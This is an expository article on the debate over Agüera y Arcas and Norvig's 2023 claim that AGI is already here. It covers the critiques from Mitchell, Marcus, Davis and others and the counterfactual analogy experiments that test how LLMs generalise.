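# Melanie Mitchell's reply to the claim that artificial general intelligence is already here

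## What Agüera y Arcas and Norvig claimed in 2023

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI with general abilities, whereas most earlier AI could do only one or a few things. Nobody has settled how general or how good it must be. In October 2023, the computer scientists Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig argued in *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here*, an essay for the magazine Noema, that systems such as ChatGPT had already achieved the most important parts of AGI. Critics, including Melanie Mitchell, could find no definition of AGI in the essay.

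Agüera y Arcas is a vice president at Google, where he founded the Paradigms of Intelligence research group. Norvig, a former research director at Google, is now at Stanford and wrote the most widely used AI textbook with Stuart Russell. Mitchell is a professor at the Santa Fe Institute and works on abstraction and analogy in AI systems.

The programs they disagree about are large language models (LLMs). An LLM is a neural network, in effect a huge set of adjustable numbers, that engineers train on a vast amount of text by having it predict a missing piece, usually the next one. Companies then usually train it further to follow instructions. Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. In autumn 2023, these were the models behind ChatGPT, Bard, LLaMA and Claude, all much weaker than the frontier models of 2026.

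For decades the only AI that worked was narrow AI, built for one task or a fixed set of tasks. Mitchell (2024), in *Debates on the nature of artificial general intelligence*, gives the example of a phone's speech recognition, which can transcribe what you say but cannot reply. The field began with a larger aim. Herbert Simon predicted in 1965 that within twenty years machines would do any work a man can do, and in 1970 Life magazine quoted Marvin Minsky as saying it would take three to eight years. When these predictions failed, the aim went out of fashion. Ben Goertzel, who kept pursuing it, told the journalist George Musser in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* (2026) that in the 1990s people took you for a nutcase if you even talked about building thinking machines. The term AGI spread in the early 2000s among researchers who wanted to revive the old aim.

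Agüera y Arcas and Mitchell had already discussed LLMs in public on 14 July 2022, at Town Hall Seattle's *How Close Are We to AI?* In *The Debate Over Understanding in AI's Large Language Models*, a survey published in a journal in 2023, Mitchell and Krakauer (2022) cited Agüera y Arcas for the view that LLMs have understanding. They also reported a poll in which 480 language researchers split 51% to 49% on whether a model trained only on text could ever understand language in some non-trivial sense.

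### The argument

Agüera y Arcas and Norvig were writing for general readers and did not number their steps. Set out in order, the argument goes like this:

1. Narrow AI does only the tasks its designers foresaw.
2. Frontier models perform competently on tasks that nobody trained them for.
3. Because they can pick up a new task from the prompt, their range extends to whatever a user can describe.
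4. An intelligence is general if its range is open in this way, even if it makes mistakes.
5. So the frontier models of 2023 had already reached generality, though they had not reached reliability.

Agüera y Arcas and Norvig never state the fourth line outright, but their conclusion doesn't follow without it. It is also the closest they come to defining "general".

Agüera y Arcas and Norvig's examples of narrow AI are MYCIN, a 1970s program that diagnosed bacterial infections and recommended treatment, the translation program SYSTRAN, and IBM's chess machine Deep Blue. They consider a system narrow if people had to anticipate its tasks, however many it performs. A network trained on many tasks at once therefore still counts as narrow, since its engineers had to think of every task beforehand and usually put together a labelled dataset for it.

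In-context learning is the ability to pick up a task from the prompt. A user can show the model a few worked examples and then give it a new case ("few-shot"), or just describe the task ("zero-shot"). Agüera y Arcas and Norvig illustrate this with a made-up word, "equiantonyms", for opposites with the same number of letters, such as love and hate. Engineers are unlikely to have ever prepared a training set of equiantonyms, but the model can still try to produce some when a user asks.

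"Learning" may overstate what happens here, because the numbers inside the network don't change. Agüera y Arcas and Manyika point out in *AI Is Evolving*, a 2025 essay also in Noema, that whatever the model picks up during a chat lasts only while it remains in the context window, the stretch of text the model can take in at one time.

The claim about tasks nobody trained the models for needs the most support, and it can be read in two ways. It can mean that no engineer set the task, which is plainly true of many things people ask of chatbots, or that the training text contained nothing much like the task, which is far harder to establish when that text includes so much of the web. The first, weaker reading is enough for the argument that the models are not narrow AI, but showing that a model can cope with real novelty requires the second.

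Agüera y Arcas holds the stronger view, partly because of his own experience. In an early 2026 interview with MIT's Poggio Lab, he described staying up late in 2021 talking to Google's LLM LaMDA. He said it could write a short working function that was not in its training data, explain why a joke was funny, and apply a term he had just defined, though it was really dumb compared with any LLM now on the web. He thought getting from there to general intelligence would take only more scale and some tweaking, not a fundamental change. His experience explains well enough why he changed his mind, but it is one man's account of some conversations, and determining how far such abilities extend would require controlled tests.

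### Five respects and a scorecard

Agüera y Arcas and Norvig name five ways in which frontier models are general. The models can discuss any topic that people have written about online, because their training text covers those topics. They can perform many kinds of task, including answering questions, summarising, transcribing speech, making decisions and calling other software. They work with text and pictures, and in some systems sound and video, and could in principle handle any sensor or motor signal. They converse in dozens of languages, and can translate between two languages even without example translations for that pair in the training data. Finally, they are instructable, by which Agüera y Arcas and Norvig mean that they are capable of in-context learning.

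These are not equally good evidence. The training text's coverage of every topic is weak evidence of how well the model can handle those topics. The point about modalities depends on the words "in principle". Translation between unpaired languages is better evidence, because the model does something its training data contained no direct examples of. Instructability matters most, because without it the model would only have a very long list of built-in tasks, and by Agüera y Arcas and Norvig's own account it would still be narrow.

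They ask the reader to think of general intelligence as "a multidimensional scorecard, not a single yes/no proposition". A model might score high on languages and low on arithmetic, and no single total would sum up its ability. This fits a little awkwardly with their title, which amounts to a yes. They reconcile the two by arguing that there is a real break between narrow and general systems, but that ability rises smoothly among general ones.

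As evidence that models improve smoothly with size, they cite work by Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo. When models are tested on five-digit arithmetic and each answer is marked simply right or wrong, small models fail everything, and scores shoot up at some larger size. When the test includes some easier sums and gives credit for each correct digit, scores rise gradually, which shows that the coarse marking caused the jump. It's a good point, but Agüera y Arcas and Norvig don't take up the awkward question of whether the break between narrow and general AI might also soften under a finer measure.

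### The comparison with ENIAC

Agüera y Arcas and Norvig predict that people will come to see the LLMs of 2023 as the first true examples of AGI, just as they now see ENIAC, from 1945, as the first general-purpose electronic computer. ENIAC has that title because its operators could program it with sequences of instructions, loops and conditional steps, which was not possible with earlier calculating machines such as the Differential Analyzer. It keeps the title even though every computer on sale today is faster, more reliable and easier to use, and has more memory.

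Norvig explained this idea in a November 2025 interview, Digital Disruption's *AGI Is Here*. He said a machine is "100% general" if it can follow instructions in order, branch on a condition, and read and write memory. Such a machine is as general as a Turing machine, the imaginary device Alan Turing used in 1936 to show what computing is, and nothing can be more general than that. He added that the early computers were general in this sense but also terrible.

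The comparison does show that a machine can be entirely general and still be slow, clumsy and always breaking down. A list of an LLM's blunders therefore does not by itself prove that it lacks generality.

But the analogy assumes that an LLM's errors are only defects of performance, like ENIAC's slowness, and not limits on its generality, which is the point in dispute. A mathematical test of generality exists for computers. It is a short list of operations that together suffice for every possible computation, given enough time and memory. Nobody has such a list for intelligence. With the right program and enough time and memory, ENIAC would reach the same answer as a modern laptop. An LLM of 2023 that got a sum wrong had produced a wrong answer, often confidently, rather than run out of time. What people will think decades from now can't serve as evidence in 2023 either.

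### How far the claim reaches

The essay's boldest claim is that "frontier language models can perform competently at pretty much any information task" that humans can do, that can be posed and answered in natural language, and on which performance can be quantified.

The first condition doesn't require anything superhuman, though Agüera y Arcas and Norvig don't say whether they mean the level of an average adult or a specialist. The second excludes plumbing, laundry and other manual labour, which they admit elsewhere in the essay remained a major challenge for the best AI of the day. The third makes the sentence testable by excluding work that has no agreed score, such as comforting a friend.

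That still leaves a huge range of tasks, including most exams, a good part of office work, and simple arithmetic. Arithmetic qualifies because humans can do it, it fits easily into words, and anyone can mark it. Yet in their opening paragraph Agüera y Arcas and Norvig list simple arithmetic mistakes among the flaws of these same models. This is hard to reconcile with their claim unless "pretty much" and "competently" are read a little loosely. The claim was defensible in 2023 if "competently" means better than chance and often useful, but false if it means that an employer could hand over the task and not check the result. They would surely agree that it was false in the second sense, since they say that models which pass the qualifying exams for law and medicine are not fully qualified to be lawyers or doctors.

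### Why others would not say so

Agüera y Arcas and Norvig thought it was fairly plain that artificial general intelligence was already here, by the everyday meanings of "general" and "intelligence". They therefore spent much of the essay giving four reasons why so few people would admit it.

One is doubt about the metrics, with which they have some sympathy. We can assume that a person who passes a bar exam can do a range of related things, but we can't assume this of a model that a company has tuned to the kinds of question on the exam. They also warn that people readily mistake fluent talk for intelligence.

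Another is loyalty to a rival theory. Some researchers hold that thinking requires manipulating explicit symbols by logical rules, and that a network trained on text can never do it. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig cite Noam Chomsky and Gary Marcus as examples, and answer that neural networks can learn symbolic representations and can, in theory, approximate any computable function to any accuracy. This refutes the claim that networks are incapable of symbol manipulation in principle, but it doesn't show what a given network will learn. John Gabrieli Buchet, who interviewed Agüera y Arcas for the Poggio Lab, raised this limitation with him, and he agreed.

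They also suspect some people of wanting to reserve intelligence for humans, or for living things, often by tying it to consciousness. They would rather separate the two, because no discovery about consciousness would change a measured score on any task. Lastly, they say that fear for their livelihoods can tempt people to deny that AI is intelligent, but they treat what AGI is and what to do about it as different questions.

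Doubts about metrics and about neural networks bear on whether the claim is true, but pride and worry about wages do not. Someone who rejects the claim out of pride or worry could still be right to reject it. The list also has no obvious place for a reader who has no objection to neural networks and no stake in human uniqueness, but suspects that the models cope less well with new tasks than Agüera y Arcas and Norvig think.

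Agüera y Arcas and Norvig divide criticism into prescriptive and empirical. A prescriptive critic says that to count as AGI, a system must pass a test and also be built in a certain way. They reject this because they think "the test itself should be sufficient", and if it isn't, someone should amend the test. An empirical critic says that AI built in a particular way won't work. They consider this a fair criticism, which a system can refute by passing a well-constructed test.

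This rule seems sensible, but it depends heavily on the test being "well-constructed". Mitchell and Krakauer describe a case in which researchers gave BERT, an earlier language model, an argument and two statements and had it pick the statement consistent with the argument. BERT did nearly as well as people. Then another group noticed that certain words in the statements, such as "not", helped to give away the answer. When they altered the items so that the words no longer helped, BERT fell to roughly the level of random guessing. The group had changed the test, as Agüera y Arcas and Norvig would have wanted, without insisting that BERT be built differently. Passing a test refutes a model's critics only if the test has no clues of this kind, and that can be hard to know at the time.

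### How they have put it since

Norvig still holds the claim but has largely lost interest in the label. In an interview with Digital Disruption, he said that he doesn't really like the term AGI, which has no clear definition. He explained that he and Agüera y Arcas had meant "general" seriously: in about 2022, programmers went from writing programs for specific jobs to writing programs that do things their inventors never thought of. He still thinks that someone from 1990 who was given one of today's chatbots would say AGI was here, and that we resist saying so because it came gradually. But he would rather work on making the systems better, safer and more reliable.

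Agüera y Arcas made the claim again in 2025, somewhat more cautiously, in work with Manyika. They wrote that there seems to be no threshold for AGI, and that if there is one, we may already have crossed it. They added that people have quietly moved from comparing AI with individual people to comparing it with all people together. They granted that an expert could still beat the models in nearly any given field, but argued that no single person had the same breadth, so individual humans were now less "general" than AI models. That is hard to deny if generality means what each can do now. But it could also mean what one can learn to do with practice, and there a person who keeps what she learns has an advantage over a model that loses it when the chat ends. Agüera y Arcas and Manyika expect future models to learn cumulatively.

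He also complains of a double standard. He told Julien Crockett (2025), in *Is There Anything “Artificial” About Artificial Intelligence?*, that when Mitchell said something at the Seattle event about LLMs lacking common sense, he asked her three or four common-sense questions on stage, and she got one wrong. They all laughed, and he says he would have done no better in a fair test. He made the point seriously to the Poggio Lab, arguing that one wrong answer to a brain teaser doesn't show that people have no model of the world, and shouldn't show that about an LLM either. You have to look at a whole distribution of problems. He's right, and a handful of impressive answers proves as little as a handful of silly ones. He grants that LLMs are "jagged", remarkably good at some things most people do badly and remarkably bad at some things most people do well. He thinks people are jagged too, with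 different strengths and weaknesses.

Agüera y Arcas restated the claim most fully in September 2026, two weeks after OpenAI released its Astra model and said that AGI might have arrived or be imminent. "We got AGI when we started to have language," he told Musser. He thinks many people who say AGI now mean superintelligence or are asking whether the AI has a soul. He treats generality and level of intelligence as separate dimensions, so a pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first LLMs were general even though they could barely put a sentence together.

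He supports this by suggesting that language is an "AGI-complete" task. In computer science, a problem is complete for a class if a method for solving it would let you solve every other problem in the class. Computer scientists prove that their problems are complete, but nobody has proved this of language. An LLM, like a chess engine, trains on a single task, but in his view predicting the next word is special because doing it well requires grammar and a great deal of knowledge about the world. He had given Crockett the example of multiplication. You can memorise the one-digit table, but multiplying three-digit numbers takes something like an algorithm, so a system trained to predict the products has to find one. This is a plausible reason why prediction might lead to general abilities, but it doesn't guarantee that it will. The LLMs of 2023 made mistakes in simple sums, so they had evidently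 not always found the algorithm.

Musser points out that language and thought are separable in people, since someone can lose language to brain damage and still be able to do mathematics, play chess or compose music. Agüera y Arcas replies that LLMs have no such clean division, and that once a model has language, there is no limit to what you can ask of it.

However, a model can accept a request without being able to carry it out. A program that accepted any request in English and returned a random sentence would have a completely open range of requests, but no one would call it intelligent. So generality must depend partly on performance, because a model has to reach some minimum level on a task to count as doing it. In 2023 the word "competently" set that minimum, if vaguely. By 2026 Agüera y Arcas was counting models that were barely articulate, which makes the minimum very low. Lowering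 it makes the claim that AGI is here easier to defend but less informative about what the machines can do.

Other veterans of the field set a higher standard. Joscha Bach told Musser that a truly intelligent system would learn and reason much better than we do from reading far less than the whole internet. Goertzel, who had been using Astra, found that it was faster than he was but did nothing he couldn't do himself, and that it lacked a creative spark.

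Agüera y Arcas does not always use "AGI" in the sense he defends. A week after Musser's article, the DeepMind Institute published the essay *Artificial symbiotic intelligence* (Bratton, Agüera y Arcas and Manyika, 2026). According to its summary, AGI "may arrive" through societies of agents that together can do more than any one model. If AGI came with the first LLMs, it cannot still be due to arrive. Most likely, "AGI" here means something grander than generality, which is the usage he had just been complaining about.

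## What Mitchell and other critics replied

Mitchell's only direct answer to the Noema essay was a short social media post in October 2023. She wrote that she saw no definition of AGI in it and no real argument for the headline claim. Marcus and Davis (2023), in *Reports of the birth of AGI are greatly exaggerated*, showed her post alongside their own objections. Gary Marcus is the cognitive scientist whom Agüera y Arcas and Norvig had singled out as a believer in symbols, and Ernie Davis is a computer scientist at New York University. They thought Mitchell was "a bit diplomatic", but at least as miffed as they were by the essay's condescension. The annoyance is understandable, because Agüera y Arcas and Norvig spend most of the essay explaining why other people won't admit that AGI is here, and much less showing that it is.

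Mitchell is right, strictly speaking, that Agüera y Arcas and Norvig don't define AGI. They begin by saying that the term means many different things to different people, and they never say which meaning they intend. But their sentence about "pretty much any information task" provides much of a definition, because it excludes Deep Blue and any program that writes lovely essays but can do nothing else. They don't give a list of tasks or a pass mark, though, so two people could apply the standard to the same model and reach opposite verdicts.

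Mitchell's complaint about the argument is roughly half right. "Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here" does reason from in-context learning to generality, though it leaves out the premise that an open range of tasks is enough for generality. It gives much less support for the word "competently". It lists the kinds of thing people can ask a model to do and mentions that models pass law and medical exams, but it never reports how often any model got anything right.

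Mitchell doesn't define AGI either. When the host of Science Friday's *‘Artificial General Intelligence’ Is Apparently Coming. What Is It?* (2025) asked her to, she said she wasn't the one to do it, because people had defined the term in so many ways that it had "almost lost any rigorous meaning". That's fair, since the burden is on whoever claims that AGI has arrived, but without a definition nobody can show that it hasn't. She did say that ChatGPT is more general than Deep Blue or the Go program AlphaGo, but can't do the range of things humans can. So she grants that LLMs are no longer narrow AI, which is a large part of Agüera y Arcas and Norvig's claim, but denies that they are as general as the name "AGI" suggests. She also predicted that people would spend 2025 trying to redefine AGI so that they could say it exists.

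### Marcus and Davis on the models of 2023

Marcus and Davis had more space than Mitchell and answered the claims one at a time. They said the sentence about information tasks was "just obviously not so". In their view, the models of the day could not competently answer questions, write factual prose, summarise, read a full-length book, check whether a claim was true, or cross-examine a hostile witness. They added that the models couldn't count or reliably follow the rules of chess, and that one critic's nine-year-old child was better at five-digit multiplication.

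Cross-examination arguably doesn't belong on the list, because Agüera y Arcas and Norvig limited their claim to tasks with a score and there is no agreed way to score it. But multiplication and the rules of chess do belong, and several failures at tasks this ordinary come close to refuting a claim about "pretty much any" task, even though a single failure wouldn't.

The objection applied to the models of the time. Frontier models of late 2026 have no trouble with five-digit multiplication or a full-length book. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig expected this kind of progress, and advised critics who found such gaps to wait a few weeks before calling AI hype, since newer models kept closing them. That was good advice about the pace of progress, but a competence that critics had to wait for the next model to see was not "already here".

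Marcus and Davis also accused the pair of an "epic act of goal-post shifting". A year earlier, Marcus had proposed a bet to Elon Musk and drawn up criteria for AGI after consulting Goertzel and Shane Legg, who had helped to coin the term. Reliability was one of the criteria, and the models fell furthest short on it. When asked, Legg agreed that the standard for AGI had dropped. Emily Bender and Alex Hanna agreed too. They read through the essay on their podcast in *Rumors of Artificial General Intelligence Have Been Greatly Exaggerated* (2023) and called its claim "a maze of hype and moving goalposts".

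Bowen Xu, a doctoral student at Temple University, gave a different history of the term in a published response to Mitchell in March 2024. He wrote that when most AI researchers were building special-purpose systems, the people who said "general" meant general-purpose, or independent of any one domain. By that meaning, Agüera y Arcas and Norvig had not changed the standard. Marcus and Xu both relied on Goertzel for their histories. Marcus had consulted him, and Xu's main authority is the 2007 introduction to the field that Goertzel wrote with Pei Wang. But Xu also quotes that introduction as requiring a general intelligence to learn to master domains it has never met before, which takes much more than attempting whatever a user describes. The older meaning therefore supports the Noema claim's use of "general", but Agüera y Arcas and Norvig would still have much to prove about learning.

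Marcus and Davis disputed the claim that current models had achieved "the most important parts" of AGI. They answered that nobody can know which parts are most important until somebody achieves AGI. True AGI might depend, for example, on planning with a detailed model of the world that the system keeps up to date, and they thought LLMs were weak at both planning and maintaining such a model. They guessed that AGI was still at least a few paradigm shifts away.

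This is a good objection if AGI is something nobody has built yet, because you can't rank the parts of a machine when you don't know what they are. It is weaker if AGI simply means general AI, as Agüera y Arcas and Norvig seem to have meant, since generality is then the most important part by definition. The objection also applies to Marcus and Davis. If the route to AGI is unknown, they can't be sure that it requires any paradigm shifts, though they say only that this is more likely.

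Two of their other arguments compare LLMs with ordinary technology. Engineers developed graphics chips for video games, and other people later used them to train neural networks and mine cryptocurrency. Physicists wanted the World Wide Web for sharing papers, and people later used it for shopping. Neither technology is AGI, so having uses its designers didn't foresee isn't enough to make something AGI. This argument is correct, and it exposes a weakness in how Agüera y Arcas and Norvig distinguish narrow systems from general ones. They could answer that someone had to write new software for each new use of the chip, whereas a user can just tell an LLM what to do.

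The other comparison is weaker. Marcus and Davis say that if LLMs were AGI, everyone would use them for everything, when in fact people working on robotics, planning and game playing mostly used other methods. But people have general intelligence if anything does, and we still use calculators. A system can be general even if specialised tools do some jobs better.

### Mitchell's essay in *Science*

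In March 2024 Mitchell wrote about AGI at greater length for the journal *Science*. She mentions the Noema claim only in passing, in a list of examples of AGI talk that also includes government strategy papers and Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Her question is whether the term has a coherent meaning. She directs much of her criticism at the expectation of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, so some of her arguments don't apply to Agüera y Arcas and Norvig's claim.

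The failed forecasts of Simon and Minsky are a reason to distrust AI researchers who announce great things, but a wrong prediction made in 1965 isn't evidence of what a model could do in 2023. Minsky's list of what the machine he predicted would do is more informative. It included reading Shakespeare and telling a joke, but also greasing a car and having a fight.

Mitchell says people dropped physical tasks from the definition of AGI because chess and search turned out to be far easier to automate than laundry and plumbing. The DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis speaks of "cognitive" tasks. OpenAI speaks of "most economically valuable work", and Mitchell thinks the word "most" is there to leave out physical jobs. She later told Scientific American, for *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?*, that the definition had been narrowed further, to whatever a person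 can do at a computer with an internet connection.

Agüera y Arcas and Norvig's term "information task" excludes physical work in much the same way. This weakens their thesis, because what they say has arrived covers much less than the field's founders promised, and the title doesn't make that clear. It doesn't refute the thesis, since they admit in the essay that the best AI still couldn't do manual labour. The exclusion also isn't obviously unfair, since we wouldn't call someone's intelligence narrow because she was paralysed from the neck down and couldn't grease a car.

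Mitchell next disputes a theory common among AI researchers, that intelligence is the ability to maximise some reward or goal. One influential paper she quotes describes general intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve its goals in many different settings. If intelligence is a single ability like this, you can imagine increasing it without limit, and a machine might increase its own by rewriting its software. You can also imagine it going badly wrong, as in Nick Bostrom's story of a superintelligent machine that is told to make paper clips and converts the whole Earth into them. Mitchell replies that most cognitive scientists see intelligence as a mixture of general and specialised abilities that mostly suit a particular evolutionary niche. People's goals grow out of innate needs and the society around them, and a more intelligent person is better at seeing what others actually intend.

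All this concerns superintelligence and has little to do with the Noema claim. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig don't define intelligence as optimisation, and they use a scorecard, rejecting the single scale as firmly as Mitchell does. Xu adds that many AGI researchers also reject the view of AGI as an optimiser. In the work he cites, an AGI system learns many goals from its environment, and these can conflict, so the paper-clip story doesn't apply. He thinks Mitchell mistook the views of a few famous companies and researchers for those of the whole field. He is probably right about that, although those companies are the ones building the systems.

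One part of the argument does apply to the Noema claim. If human abilities suit a niche, then perhaps humans aren't general either. Mitchell told Science Friday that people have specific kinds of intelligence that are good for the environments they live in. The psychologist Alison Gopnik went further in Scientific American and said that there is no such thing as general intelligence, "artificial or natural". In her view, different abilities can interfere with each other. Young children, for example, have changeable minds, which makes them quick learners but poor long-term planners.

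If Gopnik is right, AGI can't exist, so it is not already here. But this objection is too easy, because it would apply however good the machines became. It also leaves open whether an LLM can do an unusually wide range of things, which is what Agüera y Arcas and Norvig wanted to assert. A defender could replace "general" with "about as broad as a person" and make much the same argument.

Mitchell's last historical point is a stronger objection. People have repeatedly been wrong about which tasks need general intelligence. Scholars once thought a machine would need it to beat humans at chess, to translate, or to hold a conversation, but each time engineers found another way. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig base their case on the everyday meanings of "general" and "intelligence", and therefore on intuition. Agüera y Arcas has since argued that mastering language brings everything else with it, which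 is similar to what people once said about chess.

Still, the three examples aren't equally good. Deep Blue plainly lacked general intelligence, because it could only play chess. A chatbot that holds a conversation can usually also write code and summarise a contract, so saying that it converses without general intelligence assumes the point in dispute. And if intuitions about intelligence are this unreliable, so is the feeling that something must be missing from an LLM. Mitchell compares the study of AGI to astrobiology, where scientists also make predictions about things nobody has seen, and concludes that settling what AGI means will take long scientific work on general principles. Xu agrees that the field needs a theory, and says he is working on a formal definition.

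### Bodies and societies

Mitchell also reports that many people who study biological intelligence doubt that anyone can separate its "cognitive" part from the rest and put it in a machine without a body. Psychologists have found that important aspects of human intelligence depend on physical and emotional experience. Other evidence shows that society and culture strongly shape each person's intelligence. She thinks a person's success probably depends more on understanding, working with and learning from other people than on any individual ability to optimise.

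These findings are about humans, and applying them to machines takes a further step. Aeroplanes fly without flapping their wings as birds do. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig can reply using their distinction between prescriptive and empirical criticism. If the critic means that nothing without a body can count as intelligent, whatever it does, they will say that the test should decide, regardless of whether the system has a body. If the critic means that a system without a body will fail at certain things, they will ask which things, and test the claim. Xu argues that even if a system's experience is tied to its body, its way of learning can still be general. He says researchers arrive at the idea of intelligence by abstracting from people, animals and groups, which means leaving out biological details.

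Xu summarises Mitchell as saying that intelligence can't exist in a machine, which is stronger than what she wrote. She was reporting other people's scepticism, and two years later she described herself as agnostic about whether intelligence needs a body, though she said that having one makes learning more efficient. So the argument from embodiment gives a reason to expect gaps in machines' abilities, most likely in tasks that draw on handling objects or having feelings. It doesn't refute the Noema claim, and someone would still have to find those gaps.

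Agüera y Arcas has come round to much the same premise as Mitchell about the social side of intelligence, and he is now affiliated with the Santa Fe Institute, as she is. In *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, published in the same journal as her essay, Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) argue that intelligence is "not a single quantity", and that it's unclear what "human scale" means when human intelligence is already collective. A Sumerian scribe who kept grain accounts didn't understand what the accounts did for the economy, and in their view the system as a whole was more intelligent than he was.

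Mitchell treats social life as something that people have and an isolated machine lacks, but Evans and his co-authors think that LLMs have already absorbed much of it, because their training text is the record of people talking to one another. They also report finding a kind of society inside single models. When the reasoning models DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B work through a hard problem, the text they produce along the way reads like several people questioning and correcting each other. Nobody trained the models to do this, and rewarding a model only for correct answers was enough to increase it. The researchers say that this conversation accounts for the models' greater accuracy, based on experiments in which they primed and amplified it.

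That result is interesting, but an argument between voices in one network is a limited form of society. The voices share a training history, so they are likely to share blind spots, while a colleague may know something you don't. Reading the record of social life is also different from taking part in it, where other people correct you and you remember the correction next week. How much that difference matters is an open question, and neither side has shown that the other is wrong.

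In their September 2026 essay, Bratton and colleagues extend the idea to the societies of agents through which AGI "may arrive". An agent is an AI system that carries out tasks on its own, often using several models and tools. Neely (2026), quoting the essay in *Agent networks*, writes that the collective intelligence will lie more in the "rules, procedures, precedents, and feedback mechanisms" that connect the agents than in any one agent.

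The essay puts AGI in the future, and so does the launch text of the DeepMind Institute, which begins "As we near AGI". Manyika, who co-wrote the essay, signed that text with Legg and Hassabis. If an LLM counts as a collective intelligence because it came from so many people's writing, AGI could be called "already here", but it would then have arrived years ago, which contradicts the claim that we are still nearing it. These societies also include people, which makes the standard rather easy to meet. An office of a hundred people with a chatbot can do every cognitive task that those people could already do without it.

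### Novelty and world models

Mitchell's view had become more specific by March 2026, when the writer Benjamin Riley interviewed her for *Reflections on AI from Melanie Mitchell, thinking human* (2026). Riley brought up a paper co-written by the AI researcher Yann LeCun that argues humans aren't very generally intelligent. Mitchell agreed that in many cases we aren't, and said that what generality we have comes more from our "social embedding" than from our individual minds.

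If she's right, a lone person is a poor standard for judging an LLM. Someone who grew up without books, teachers or conversation would do badly on most of the tasks used to compare humans with machines. She also can't fault LLMs for getting their breadth from what other people have written, because to a large extent we do too. Her view leaves room for the societies of agents that Agüera y Arcas hopes for, provided the agents really learn from one another.

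She also said dealing with novelty takes a world model, or a collection of them. A world model is an internal picture of how some part of the world works, which you can use to predict what will happen in an unfamiliar situation. Analogy is part of this, since it lets you apply what you know about one situation to another. She doesn't think LLMs have this capacity yet. Marcus and Davis had suspected the same in 2023.

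This is a better objection to the Noema claim than anything in her *Science* essay, because it concerns what the models can do and doesn't depend on how they were built or what "general" means. A model without a usable picture of how a task works should make mistakes when the task changes in an unfamiliar way. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig said in 2023 that frontier models already performed competently on novel tasks, so an experiment could show that one side is mistaken, at least on this point.

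## Whether failures on altered tasks count against general intelligence

If a model solves a puzzle but fails when someone changes a detail that shouldn't matter, it may never have had a general ability to solve such puzzles and may have only learned something about the familiar version. In *Reasoning or Reciting?*, Wu and colleagues (2023) tested this idea by changing the rules of familiar tasks to create what they called counterfactual tasks. A model with a general method should do about as well on both versions, while a model whose method only fits the usual rules should do worse on the altered one. The four models they tested did better than chance on most of the altered tasks, but Wu and colleagues concluded that the models' ability depended "at least in part" on methods that don't transfer.

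The words "in part" matter because a system can rely on familiarity and still have the underlying ability. A fast typist slows down if you swap two keys on her keyboard, but she still knows how to type. Similarly, a lower score on altered tasks shows that familiarity helped, but the score would have to nearly collapse to show that familiarity explained all of the original performance.

Agüera y Arcas and Norvig admitted that frontier models make mistakes, so a few mistakes don't refute their view. But they also claimed that the models perform competently on tasks nobody trained them for. If scores collapsed whenever a task departed from the training text, that claim would be false, and the flaw, unlike ENIAC's slowness, would limit the models' generality. Mitchell didn't use this argument in her post about the Noema essay or in her 2024 essay on AGI. It comes from her experiments, which tested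 other people's claims about particular models.

### Reordered alphabets

In *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022), Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu compared GPT-3 with 57 undergraduates on letter-string analogies, and GPT-3 did better than the students on most types of problem. Douglas Hofstadter invented these puzzles to study how people make analogies, and Mitchell worked on them with him.

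If a b c d changes to a b c e, what does q r s t change to? The last letter has moved one step along the alphabet, so the natural answer is q r s u. If b and u swap places, the alphabet begins a u c d e and later runs r s t b v w, and the example becomes a u c d changing to a u c e. The rule is the same, but b now comes after t, so the answer is q r s b, and anyone who still answers q r s u is using the ordinary alphabet.

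In *Using Counterfactual Tasks to Evaluate the Generality of Analogical Reasoning*, Lewis and Mitchell (2024) made 28 alphabets of this kind by reordering 2, 5, 10 or 20 letters, and two more out of symbols. They gave the puzzles to GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and to 136 people recruited online. Across all the alphabets, people got 75% right, GPT-3 49%, GPT-4 45% and GPT-3.5 35%. People did about equally well with every alphabet. The models did worse with reordered letters, and much worse still with symbols. Some of the models' wrong answers came from using the ordinary alphabet, a mistake very few people made.

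*Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Lewis and Mitchell, 2024) added harder letter puzzles and other kinds of analogy, and its results were more mixed. In one kind, the solver fills in the blank in a grid of digits. GPT-4 scored 81% on the standard version, and people scored 72%. When Lewis and Mitchell moved the blank from the bottom right corner to a random position, GPT-4 fell to 48%, while people scored 77%. This is a striking failure, because GPT-4 could identify where the blank was. But replacing the digits with symbols made almost no difference to its score, so it wasn't just matching familiar strings of digits.

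People had trouble too. On letter puzzles that required one extra step, such as applying the rule to doubled letters, they got only 36% right, and they did much worse when symbols replaced the letters. If any large drop in accuracy proved the lack of a general ability, people would also lack a general ability to make analogies.

Stevenson, Pafford and colleagues (2024), in *Can large language models generalize analogy solving like children can?*, a study Mitchell worked on, gave simpler puzzles to adults, to children aged seven to nine, and to several models. These are some of the average scores:

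| | Latin alphabet | Greek alphabet | Symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | 88% | 91% | 89% |
| Children | 62% | 66% | 67% |
| GPT-4o | 85% | 63% | 48% |
| Claude 3.5 | 68% | 62% | 46% |

GPT-4o did much better than the children on problems that used the ordinary alphabet, but much worse on those that used symbols. Someone who had seen only the ordinary-alphabet results would have expected it to beat the children on all three versions of the task.

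### Was it only a problem with counting?

Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2025), in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, gave another explanation. They argued that using a shuffled alphabet requires working out each letter's position, and that LLMs are bad at counting. GPT-4 got 22% of their shuffled-alphabet puzzles right. A version of GPT-4 that could write and run code did about as well as people, but got only 23% right when they told it not to use code. GPT-4 did better when it was allowed to reason in words before answering, but still worse than people.

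Nobody had told the model to use code in this way. In an example from the 2024 preprint of the same paper, it found that the letters were at positions 12, 13, 14 and 15 in one string and 12, 13, 14 and 17 in the changed string. It then applied the same change to the new string, raising the last letter's position by two. Webb and his co-authors also tried a second shuffled alphabet of their own, in case the model had seen the first one in training, and the model's scores were nearly the same.

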